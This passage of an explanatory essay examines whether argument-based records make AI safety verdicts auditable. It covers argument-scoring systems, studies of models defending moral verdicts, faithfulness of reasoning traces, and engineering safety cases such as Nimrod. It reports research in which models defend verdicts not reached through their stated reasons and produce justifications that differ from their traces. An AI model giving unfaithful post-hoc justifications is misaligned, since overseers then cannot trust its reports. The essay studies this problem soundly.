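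ArgEval also gives some evidence on whether critical questions help. In half of its versions, the model wrote its arguments using a scheme with three such questions, about contraindications, net benefit and better alternatives. The scheme raised the match rate in six of eight comparisons, by as much as 25 points, and lowered it in the other two, once by 15 points.

To test corrections, the researchers chose a version of middling quality and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about one treatment and clarified two descriptions that the model used to extract facts about surgery. The match rate across all 360 patients rose from 80% to 88%.

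That is a large gain from one case, but the test made it easy. The invented patients combine a few values of five characteristics, so a third of them have a tumour in the same place as the corrected patient. The scoring was also lenient, because a score just below 0.5 counted as a match for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended", and the correction moved one treatment to just below 0.5. The system's ranking of the treatments, measured separately, improved only from 0.965 to 0.978.

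Messages to an assistant vary much more than these patients do. If a reviewer gives less weight to the general argument that a writer may be someone the lock should keep out, the next daughter and the next thief will both get an answer sooner. A developer would want to rerun old cases before accepting such a change.

### Rules in place of scores

A designer can avoid scoring arguments by writing logical rules, as Lyu and Rahmani did with the eight rules that judge a response from its recorded attributes. Rules can also take severity into account explicitly. Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda, in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning*, propose a system in which a language model extracts evidence from medical abstracts and ordinary code weighs it. They apply it by hand to three patients who might take semaglutide, a weight-loss drug:

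- For a patient with obesity alone, the evidence that the drug works meets no opposition, and the result is "prescribe".
- For a patient who also has a stomach condition, the known side effects count against the drug. No rule settles the conflict, so the result is "undecided".
- For a patient with a history of depression, disputed reports of psychiatric harm count against it. A further rule favours caution when the possible harm is grave enough, and the result is "withhold".

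The evidence is the same each time, and a doctor who disagrees with the recommendation can identify the rule or fact responsible for it. Marcos and colleagues have not yet tested the system, and they warn that any evidence the model invents or misclassifies would carry through to the recommendation.

In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that each fact relevant to the policy holds, and the guard computes the verdict from these estimates using logical rules that have their own probabilities. In the medicine box example, a reviewer could then see whether a refusal came from a low probability that the writer is allowed to open the box or from a strict rule about locks.

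Rules can also check a verdict instead of producing it. In *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, Galitsky uses a language model to turn medical knowledge and a patient's complaint into a defeasible logic program, a set of rules in which stronger ones can override weaker ones. A solver then runs the program. If the model's diagnosis is gout but the patient's fever leads the solver to immune arthritis, the system flags the model's answer.

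Galitsky tested the check on three sets of 1,000 answers, half of which contained an inserted error. The check raised GPT-5's F1 at detecting the errors from 0.53 to 0.72 on general questions, from 0.61 to 0.77 on medical ones and from 0.49 to 0.68 on a set about everyday inferences. The errors were randomly chosen details that contradicted the rest of the answer, which are probably easier to catch than plausible mistakes. Fewer than 1% of the original answers contained an error, so the test also gives little evidence of how many false alarms the check would raise in ordinary use. Because a model also writes the rules, a mismatch could come from an error in either the answer or the program.

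### Has the judgment only moved?

All of these systems face the same objection. Readers can check how the verdict is calculated from the scores, but the model still chooses the arguments and their scores, and nothing explains why the daughter's reason gets 0.4 rather than 0.7.

The way these systems get their scores supports the objection. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of Freedman and colleagues' method, asks the model for them directly. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also scores it, and the paper cautions that the resulting strengths are not calibrated probabilities. An argument's strength also depends on the formula used. If an argument has a base score of zero and no other argument supports or attacks it, that paper's formula gives it a strength of 0.5, whereas DF-QuAD would leave it at zero.

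Using a different model as the scorer does not remove the problem. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had three small models write arguments about the same three kinds of claim and had GPT-4o mini score them. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, the system was correct on 72% of misconceptions, 70% of claims that need several steps and 58% of medical claims. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim itself, accuracy rose to 84%, 80% and 72%.

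Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from the model's starting confidence in the claim, a number that no argument explains. GPT-4o mini alone was right 80%, 79% and 76% of the time, so adding the arguments raised accuracy slightly on the first two sets and lowered it on the third. Similarly, in Freedman and colleagues' table, nearly every model did better when the claim started at the model's own confidence.

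In these methods, the step from the scores to the verdict is faithful by construction. Developers often describe the verdicts themselves this way, but the scores may depend on more than the arguments' content. For example, fluent English could raise the score of the daughter's reason from 0.4 to 0.7. With the two attacks at 0.1 and 0.5, that would change the verdict from refusing to helping, even though the calculation is correct.

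A defender can reply that moving the judgment is still worthwhile. "How strong is the evidence that the lock is there to keep her out?" is a narrower question than "Should the assistant help?", and a reviewer can disagree with one answer without redoing the rest. Comparing the scores for fluent and clumsy messages can also reveal a bias that is too small to change the verdict. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to the passage it came from, so that a reviewer can spot an invented premise.

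Developers can also train the scores. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on claims with known answers. They ran its scores through DF-QuAD and adjusted the model to bring the result closer to the truth. They also allowed a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. On that scale, the first version of the medicine box record still leads to refusal, but both corrected versions would be uncertain, and a designer could send them to a person.

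The next table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B on a balanced set of claims and on claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The last column shows how well the scores agreed with an expected ranking of arguments from strong to weak, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Method | Balanced claims | Fact-checked claims | Agreement with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.5% | 45.4% | Not applicable |
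| Direct answer, fine-tuned | 65.9% | 44.6% | Not applicable |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.88 |
| Arguments, scores trained on verdicts | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.71 |
| Arguments, scores also trained on ranking and consistency | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.92 |

The method did worse than direct answers before training and slightly better after it, although a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly scored highest on the fact-checked claims, at 48.5%. This answers part of the objection, because the scores no longer depend only on whatever a model outputs when prompted.

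But the scores that gave the best verdicts on the balanced claims were worse for distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. When the researchers also trained for sensible rankings and for consistent scores across paraphrases, the advantage on those claims disappeared. A reviewer reads a score of 0.7 as a judgment about the argument, but training on verdicts rewards any score that produces the right verdict.

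Training also needs known answers. A factual claim has one, but whether an assistant should help the daughter depends on a policy and on the person applying it. Training would therefore fit the scores to that person's verdicts, including any mistakes.

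## What does it show when a model can defend its verdict?

Two careful people can disagree about whether an assistant should help the daughter, so an evaluator has no agreed answer to score a model's verdict against. The evaluator can instead score the model's defence of its verdict. Current models do well on this kind of test, but a model might write a good defence that doesn't describe how it reached the verdict.

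### Questioning a model about its own argument

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because none has a clearly preferred answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate its reasoning trace from its justification and carry out the remaining steps on each.
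2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argumentation scheme in the text, usually from a list of thirteen. It then rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers.

The scoring uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's three criteria for a good argument. The premises must be acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, and relevant to the conclusion. Together they must also give good grounds for the conclusion, meaning enough reason to accept it. Suppose a model argues that the daughter may open the medicine box because dementia is a cruel disease. That premise is acceptable but irrelevant. "She is his daughter" is relevant, but it isn't enough, because families sometimes lock medicines away from relatives. Good grounds are the hardest criterion to meet,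 because irrelevant premises never provide them and even acceptable, relevant premises may not.

The judges scored every answer from 1 to 3 on each criterion, then scored the whole defence in a similar way. For the whole defence, "sufficiency" meant dealing adequately with the critical questions. A defence failed if it received a 1 on any of these measures. The judges also scored whether the model kept to one position, but this did not count towards failure.

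The study produced 6,778 sets of scores, each from one judge for one defence. In the table, average scores run from 0 to 1, and a defence that partly met every criterion would score 0.5. The last column shows how often Claude found the same scheme in a model's trace and its justification:

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Kept to one position (0 to 1) | Same scheme in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
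| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Not applicable |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

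Overall, 18.2% of defences failed, and Claude and Llama accounted for two thirds of the failures. Nearly all the failures were on grounds or sufficiency. Hardly any model gave irrelevant answers.

Claude and DeepSeek have the same average score, although Claude failed almost thirteen times as often. The judges found Claude's claims more acceptable than DeepSeek's but gave Claude by far the lowest marks for sufficiency. An evaluator who compared only the averages would miss these differences.

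### Why hedging lowered the scores

Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but they contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in the defences with weak grounds and 9 times in the others. Expressions of doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 27% of the defences with weak grounds and 19% of the others.

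Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of cases. More often, a model added conditions to its verdict when questioned. This lowers the score for grounds because the answers no longer fully support the original claim. Henselmans and colleagues cite Walton's view that an arguer who retreats whenever a question becomes difficult makes the discussion pointless.

But adding a condition can also be the right response to a good question. For example, a critic might ask whether there is another way to get the father his dose, and the model might reply, "A pharmacist might be able to help, but I can't tell whether one is open." That answer is more accurate than "no", but it could receive a lower score. The dilemmas in this study were ambiguous by design, so a model that expressed no doubt about them would often be overconfident.

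Henselmans and colleagues accept much of this objection. They point out that nobody in the test can accept or reject a concession, whereas in a real conversation a concession may help two people reach agreement. To separate honest concessions from evasion, they also looked for phrases such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

The study does not show that hedging itself caused the low scores. A model may hedge because its reasons are weak, and the judges may have marked down the reasons. Removing the hedges from some defences and scoring them again would help separate the two explanations.

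### How far can the scores be trusted?

The two judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6% of cases, and a person settled the other 352. Because failures were uncommon, the judges would often have agreed by chance. Two judges who each marked a random 18% of defences as failures would agree about 70% of the time.

The judges also agreed least on the two models that failed most, disagreeing on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's. These two models account for about two thirds of all disagreements. At their failure rates, judges guessing at random would agree about half the time, so agreement of about 70% is only moderately better than chance.

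Claude classified all the schemes, wrote the critical questions, scored the answers, and was one of the models tested. GPT-5.4 was also both a judge and a subject. Neither seems to have given itself fewer failing grades than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 failed Claude on sufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself, and the two judges almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's failures. But both judges could still prefer the same style of argument, and their agreement would not reveal that.

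Some of the traces were not what the models had written while reasoning. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's trace, so the researchers could score only its justification. For Claude and Gemini, they had summaries that the developers supplied. Llama often did not follow the format that separated its reasoning from its answer, and its whole response then counted as the trace. Llama's high failure rate therefore partly reflects a processing error.

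### The trace was better defended than the justification

Henselmans and colleagues predicted only that models would defend their reasoning traces no worse than the polished justifications that followed, but the models defended their traces slightly better. The advantage was between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all scores were already at the maximum. According to the abstract, the result held for every model on every criterion, but the detailed results include a few small reversals. For example, GLM scored 0.54 for sufficiency when defending its trace and 0.55 when defending its justification.

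A justification written for a user may leave out risks and trade-offs that the trace includes. The test also favoured the trace, because a model defending its trace could see both texts, while one defending its justification could see only that. Length is less likely to explain why the traces did better. GLM gained least overall even though its traces were the longest relative to its justifications, and Claude's summarised traces did better than its justifications despite being shorter.

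In both cases, the judges scored answers that the model wrote after it had reached its verdict. A model can therefore defend a trace well even if the reasoning in it didn't produce the verdict. Checking whether it did takes an edit test or something similar.

### Does the argument change between trace and justification?

Claude found the same scheme in a model's trace and justification in 58% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The largest change was in arguments from consequences, which rose from about 8% of traces to 16% of justifications. Value-based practical reasoning fell from 72% to 67%. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text, so models recast their reasoning in those terms. Someone who read only the justifications would then overestimate how much the models' reasoning relies on consequences.

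This finding depends on Claude's labels, and the paper does not report how often Claude gives the same text the same label twice. The 89.6% agreement is for the scoring of answers, not the choice of scheme. If Claude repeated its label only 78% of the time, the results for the five models at 77% to 80% could arise even if those models never changed their argument. Llama had the lowest rate of agreement, perhaps partly because its format was misread. Claude's traces were summaries, but that alone probably doesn't explain its low rate, because Gemini's traces were also summaries and Gemini had the highest rate.

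People find this task hard. In *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez, 2019), two linguistics students with little training labeled arguments in Swedish newspaper editorials with Walton's schemes. They marked exactly the same premises in 14 arguments, but chose the same scheme for only three of those. In an earlier study of 505 arguments, Walton, Reed and colleagues gave annotators a decision tree, and agreement reached 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

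A model may agree with itself more consistently than two people agree with each other. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) found that repeated runs of the same model agreed much more closely than human raters did, although they were rating the quality of arguments, not naming their schemes. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) shows how to check the consistency of labels by having three models from different developers each label every argument three times.

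Random errors would affect traces and justifications alike, so they cannot easily explain why arguments from consequences doubled. A consistent bias could explain the increase. For example, Claude might tend to label any short passage that mentions an outcome as an argument from consequences. To rule this out, a researcher could rewrite each trace in the style of a justification, without changing the argument, and check whether the label stays the same.

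A new scheme label may also overstate how much the argument has changed. Value-based practical reasoning already includes the effects of an action, along with the goal and value they serve. If the argument in a model's trace is that opening the box will get the father his dose and so protect his health, but its justification includes only the dose, the label may change even though the argument is only shorter.

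Henselmans and colleagues also call value-based practical reasoning the most stable scheme, because 81% of the traces that used it led to justifications that used it too. But 67% of all justifications used that scheme, so a high figure was likely anyway. Arguments from consequences carried over from trace to justification less often, 61% of the time, but that is much further above their 16% share of all justifications.

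### A score based on Toulmin's model

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a cheaper way to score reasoning, unrelated to Chang and Chang's record of the same name. A small trained model labels each sentence of a trace with Toulmin's six roles and two more, for checking one's progress and evaluating a result. Fixed rules then calculate a score:

*score = 0.7V + 0.3C*

*V* is the average validity of the sentences. A plain claim or piece of evidence gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. *C* measures how well the sentences follow one another:

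*C = ½((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)*

Kim and Yang count moving from evidence to a claim as a good transition, but moving from a comment on one's own progress to a qualifier as a bad one, because they treat it as hesitation.

This score penalises hedging, which is odd for a measure based on Toulmin. In his example, Harry is "presumably" a British subject because the argument has exceptions. Under these rules, "Harry was born in Bermuda" gets 1 and "Harry is presumably a British subject" gets 0.5, so *V* is 0.75. Leaving out "presumably" would raise *V* to 1 but make the argument worse. A safety judgment would likewise score higher if its assumptions were left unstated.

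Kim and Yang had answer keys for their main test, so they could compare the average score with accuracy. For seven models on 39 sets of questions, they found a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Part of this may come from the difficulty of the questions, since models probably hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard ones. On a single test, the score can rank models badly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition but scored 0.605, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 77% and scored 0.644.

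In a second test, Kim and Yang used the score to predict which of two responses GPT-4.1 would prefer. It was right 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, which is no better than chance.

They also used the score to train a small model on school mathematics. Rewarding correct answers and longer reasoning raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding the score to the reward raised it to 84.7%. This is good evidence that the score can help train a model where correct answers are available, but weaker evidence that it can do so for safety judgments, which usually have no answer key. Kim and Yang warn that a trace can score well by reasoning fluently from a false premise, such as the claim that the daughter's message proves she may open the box.

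Neither method tests faithfulness. Henselmans and colleagues validated their scores by comparing two judges, and Kim and Yang validated theirs against correct answers and a judge's preferences. A model could do well on both while giving reasons that did not influence its verdict.

### The case for judging the argument

Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, hold that this may not matter. Their case has three premises:

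1. Nobody can observe the processes in another person's brain that lead to a decision.
2. Society still manages to judge people, by evaluating the arguments and evidence they give.
3. Modern AI models are opaque in a similar way.

They conclude that people should judge AI models by arguments that others can verify, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Cakar and Kristensson demonstrated the idea on risk assessments written by a team of AI agents. Their software extracts the claims from an assessment and identifies which ones support or attack each other. A user can add known facts, and the software flags any claim that a fact contradicts. In one test, they added facts that contradicted statements they had picked from an assessment, and the software found the conflicts. They did not test whether the arguments in the assessment had led the agents to their conclusions, and on their view they did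 not need to.

The first premise is sound, and people may know less about their own decisions than they think. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many praised features of the response they had rejected.

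That result makes the second premise harder to use. If people can sincerely defend choices they never made, their arguments are a poor guide to how they decided. Society may still judge a mathematical proof by its argument alone, since readers can check each step. But when an employer gives a plausible reason for dismissing someone, a court may ask whether it was the real reason. People also judge decision-makers by their record and by whether they treat similar cases alike.

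The third premise is true as far as opacity goes, but a person who defends a decision usually has a fairly stable position, and a model may not. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote each situation in five ways that kept every morally relevant detail the same, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. None of the nine behaved consistently across all three tasks.

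Henselmans and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to defend a verdict does not mean it can keep that verdict consistent. If one wording leads a model to intervene and another leads it to wait, it may have a good argument for each choice.

### The case against relying on the argument

Writing in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. They also identify what they call the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

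The argument against relying on a model's defence of its verdict has two premises. First, a fluent model can defend almost any verdict, however it reached the verdict. Second, a good defence is evidence of how the model decided only if the model would have been less likely to produce that defence after deciding in some other way.

The second premise follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the stated reasons produced a verdict. If a model gives a good defence 95% of the time when the reasons did produce the verdict and 90% of the time when they didn't, a good defence raises the reviewer's estimate only to about 51%. If the 90% were 50% instead, the estimate would rise to about 66%. The dispute is therefore mainly about how well models defend verdicts that did not come from their stated reasons.

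Some experiments suggest that models easily defend answers picked at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and found that it had not settled on any of them. They then picked an option using the random sampling that generates the model's words, and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported it.

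Wu got more mixed results when calmly telling fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time, and in one case DeepSeek-V3 praised the response it had just criticised. When Wu had models give their first choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been checking its earlier text. Six models almost always objected whether or not they had given reasons. An objection shows that a model noticed the mistake, but it doesn't show that the model would have struggled to defend the other response.

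A model may also defend a verdict firmly because it has already committed to it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an answer when told the answer was its own, but not when told it came from another model.

Other evidence suggests that models can't defend every answer equally well. Henselmans and colleagues cite debate experiments in which models assigned to defend a wrong answer were less persuasive and more likely to concede. A good defence is therefore some evidence for a verdict when only one answer is correct and the available facts can show that the others are wrong. It is weaker evidence in the medicine box case, where the facts support a reasonable argument on each side.

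Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that sceptics have underrated LLMs. They asked models to write the same kind of marking guide that philosophers had written for analysing moral dilemmas. Guides by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, although their ordinary answers to the dilemmas were clearly worse. Even weak models therefore seem able to identify which considerations matter. This ability helps a model reason well, but it would also help it defend a verdict it had reached for other reasons. Zhu and Lazar leave open the deeper question of how performance relates to competence.

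Henselmans and colleagues claim a more limited result against the facsimile problem. If models only imitated moral reasoning, their arguments might fail when someone challenged each step, but they mostly held up. A good enough imitation would hold up too, however. They never asked a model to defend the opposite verdict on the same dilemma, which would have shown how much of the score depends on the verdict being the model's own.

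### When is the argument enough?

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from an argument. Someone who only needs to know whether a conclusion is justified can check the premises and steps, regardless of where the argument came from. For example, if a model refuses to explain a procedure because a written policy forbids it, a reviewer can read the policy and confirm that the refusal is justified.

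This is not possible in the medicine box case, because nobody can check whether the writer is allowed to open the box. The reviewer has to rely partly on the model's judgment about when to believe people, and that judgment will also affect how it answers the next thousand messages from carers. A good argument for helping this daughter does not show that the model would help another daughter who wrote less fluently.

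Haas and colleagues recommend tests that vary the details of a case. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers teaches, explains that some details should change a verdict and others should not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers also recommend using unfamiliar cases that a model cannot answer from memory and asking the same question in several formats.

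In the medicine box example, a tester could send the daughter's message in ten wordings, with and without the detail that a nurse locked the box after a double dose, and ask the model to defend its verdict each time. If that detail made no difference to the verdict, or if the model helped with one wording and refused another with the same facts, its defences would be poor evidence of how it decides, however well it answered the critical questions.

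## Do argument records help people find errors?

A written argument can help a person notice that a model's verdict is wrong even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model decided, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Engineers have written structured safety arguments for decades, but hardly anyone has measured whether these make systems safer. Experiments on intelligence analysts, students and AI users suggest that people learn from building an argument, while reading a finished one can make them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

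### What an auditor needs besides the argument

An auditor who opens the record of the medicine box refusal three months later will find the premises, the harm assessment and the verdict in the completed template. But the developer may have since replaced the model or rewritten the rule about locked boxes, and the auditor cannot tell which versions produced the refusal. The record should identify the model and rule versions. If the daughter wrote again that evening and the assistant changed its answer, the record should show that too.

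The record format that Chang and Chang proposed in July 2026 has fields for most of this information. The table matches some of them to the medicine box case:

| What the auditor wants to know | Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What wrote the record? | `writer_id` | The assistant's name |
| Which rules applied? | `policy_version` | The March version of the rule on locked boxes |
| Where did each premise come from? | `provenance` and `source_credibility` | The writer's message, which nobody checked |
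| What did the model leave unanswered? | `missing` | Whether a pharmacy is open tonight |
| What changed later? | `revision_history` | The writer added that her brother keeps the key |
| What did anyone do about the verdict? | `consumer_actions` | A reviewer overturned the refusal |

An auditor who wants to repeat the judgment, or to edit a premise and see whether the verdict changes, needs to know which model to run. The format has no separate field for the model's version, so a designer would have to add one or include the version in `writer_id`. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a design in which every part of an argument that a model drafts must link to the model's version, the prompt's version, the documents the model retrieved, and any changes a person made.

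Software in Moghaddam's design also rejects any claim that has no evidence attached, unless the record labels it as an assumption that a person must approve. This would stop a model from entering "the writer may open the box" as a fact without evidence. But the software only checks that the claim links to a permitted source, so a model could pass the check by linking the claim to the daughter's message, which never mentions permission.

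Nobody can alter a stored record in Chang and Chang's system. A correction becomes a new version linked to the old one, so the auditor can see the model's judgment at the time. Their example is an invented flood rescue, in which a planner wants to send a boat through a northern channel to reach four stranded residents. A prediction model gives the plan a 92% chance of success but also flags the situation as unlike its known cases. The record's verdict is therefore "defer", and its `missing` field lists a current view of the channel. A drone then finds debris there, so a second version of the record rejects the northern route, and a separate record supports sending the boat by a longer route to the south.

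An auditor who saw only the final plan would not know that the system had nearly sent the boat into the debris. The history shows why the system waited and which observation determined its decision.

The system also withholds any lasting action when a record is incomplete or unreadable. That suits a rescue boat or an agent about to delete a file better than it suits an assistant answering questions. Refusing the daughter because a field is blank could leave her father without his dose, so a designer might prefer to send incomplete records to a person.

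Chang and Chang report no performance results. The figures in their flood example are invented, and they leave their main experiment to future work. That experiment would compare the mistakes of two identical agents doing the same tasks for several weeks, where only one agent has to write a record before storing a memory. Chang and Chang also warn that their automatic checks test whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so a model that invents its evidence could pass them all.

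### How engineers argue that a system is safe

Safety cases are the closest thing to a long trial of argument records. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can enter service. A safety case covers a whole system over its lifetime, whereas a safety template covers one decision, but both require someone to write down why a risk is acceptable so that someone else can check.

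In *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2011) describe how engineers build a safety argument. The developer and other interested parties first agree on a goal, such as ensuring that a device does not harm people. The developer then breaks the goal into specific claims and supports each with evidence. Many engineers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, the strategy that connects them, and evidence.

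One example is a portable pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Engineers identify eight hazards, including an overdose, a dead battery and an allergic reaction. The main claim is that the pump is acceptably safe because the engineers have dealt with all eight. Each hazard then needs its own supporting argument. For an overdose, the claim might be that the pump's software never calculates a dose above a set maximum, with a mathematical proof and 400 tests as evidence.

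Yuan and Kelly collected ten argumentation schemes that engineers use in such arguments and gave each its own critical questions. The table lists one question for each scheme:

| Scheme | How the argument runs | One critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | Engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, so the system is acceptably safe | How complete is the list of hazards? |
| Functional decomposition | Each safety-related function is safe and none interferes dangerously with another, so the system is safe | Is the list of functions complete? |
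| Fault tree | A diagram of possible causes gives the hazard a certain probability, so that is its probability | Are the root causes independent? |
| Historical data | The event has been rare, so it will stay rare | Has anything changed that makes past experience irrelevant? |
| Formal verification | A proof shows that the software meets its specification, so it does | Did the engineers carry out the proof properly? |
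| Verification testing | Tests show that the system meets its specification, so it does | How rigorous were the tests? |
| Validation testing | The system worked safely in trials, so it is safe | How closely did the trials match real use? |
| Diverse evidence | Several pieces of evidence each support the claim, so it is true | Are they independent of one another? |
| Redundancy | The system has duplicate components, so it is reliable | Did the designers build each one differently? |
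| Development process | The engineers followed a standard process, so they did the work properly | Does the process apply to this situation? |

These questions can make a reviewer look harder at impressive evidence, such as 400 tests without an overdose. Even if the tests fairly represent real use, a pump with a failure rate as high as 0.75% would still pass all 400 about one time in twenty. A pump that delivers several doses a day would need much stronger evidence, such as the proof.

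The proof has a weakness too, because a specification can be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The software allowed braking only when the aircraft was down on both sides, and a crosswind had tilted it onto one side. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to a hazard that nobody had identified. It is right to ask "How complete is the list of hazards?", but asking would not have revealed that crosswinds were missing.

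### The Nimrod safety case

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Leaking fuel had fed the fire. The aircraft's safety case listed fuel leaks as a hazard but rated them "improbable" because recorded leaks had been rare.

The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). According to MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety", in which people write arguments instead of reducing risks.

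Yuan and Kelly treat the fuel leak entry as an argument from historical data and match the Review's criticisms to their critical questions for that scheme:

- **Is the source credible?** The incident database might not have included every small leak.
- **Do other sources agree?** Maintenance staff thought that leaks were far more frequent.
- **Does the number justify the label?** Someone could dispute whether a risk of one in a million counts as "improbable".
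- **Will the future resemble the past?** The absence of an accident so far does not guarantee that none will happen.
- **Has anything changed?** Engineers had modified the aircraft so that it could refuel in flight.

They suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That is possible, but they wrote the questions knowing what had gone wrong and did not test whether engineers with the list would have found the mistake beforehand. The question about other sources would have helped only if the reviewer had asked the maintenance staff, and a reviewer who wrote "no known disagreement" without asking them would have completed the list and approved the same error.

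### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe. In a 2014 mailing-list message titled *NYTimes*, Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias.

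Leveson prefers regulation that prescribes particular procedures. Engineers who must follow a fixed process cannot choose which evidence to present, so in her view the bias does not arise. She also doubts that regulators could find enough experts to judge every kind of argument. When she wrote, Norway's offshore regulator had about 100 people checking 105 installations, while American agencies had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

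Defenders reply that prescribed procedures have a similar weakness. Tracy White, who used safety cases in dealing with a regulator, argued in response to Leveson that prescription lets engineers claim a system is safe because they completed the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks were enough. Yuan and Kelly also note that a team can follow every required step and still leave a dangerous fault in its software.

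Another reply is that critics are describing bad safety cases. Researchers who developed the method wanted engineers to start the argument early, so it could influence the design. British defence standards require people to keep looking for evidence against the argument throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases for advanced AI. They say these often use test results to defend a finished model instead of guiding earlier decisions.

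This reply is somewhat persuasive, but on this view the written argument is not enough, and somebody has to challenge it. Yuan and Kelly say this challenge is too often missing in practice. If good safety cases depend on determined critics, a regulator would want to know how much those critics could have found without the document.

An argument template falls between the two approaches. Its designer sets the questions, so a model can't leave out the section on harm. But the model still chooses what to write there and can be selective, just as an engineer who wants approval can report only the reassuring tests.

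### Have safety cases made anything safer?

Supporters and critics of safety cases both cite offshore oil. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says major accidents in the North Sea stopped after safety cases became compulsory there. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

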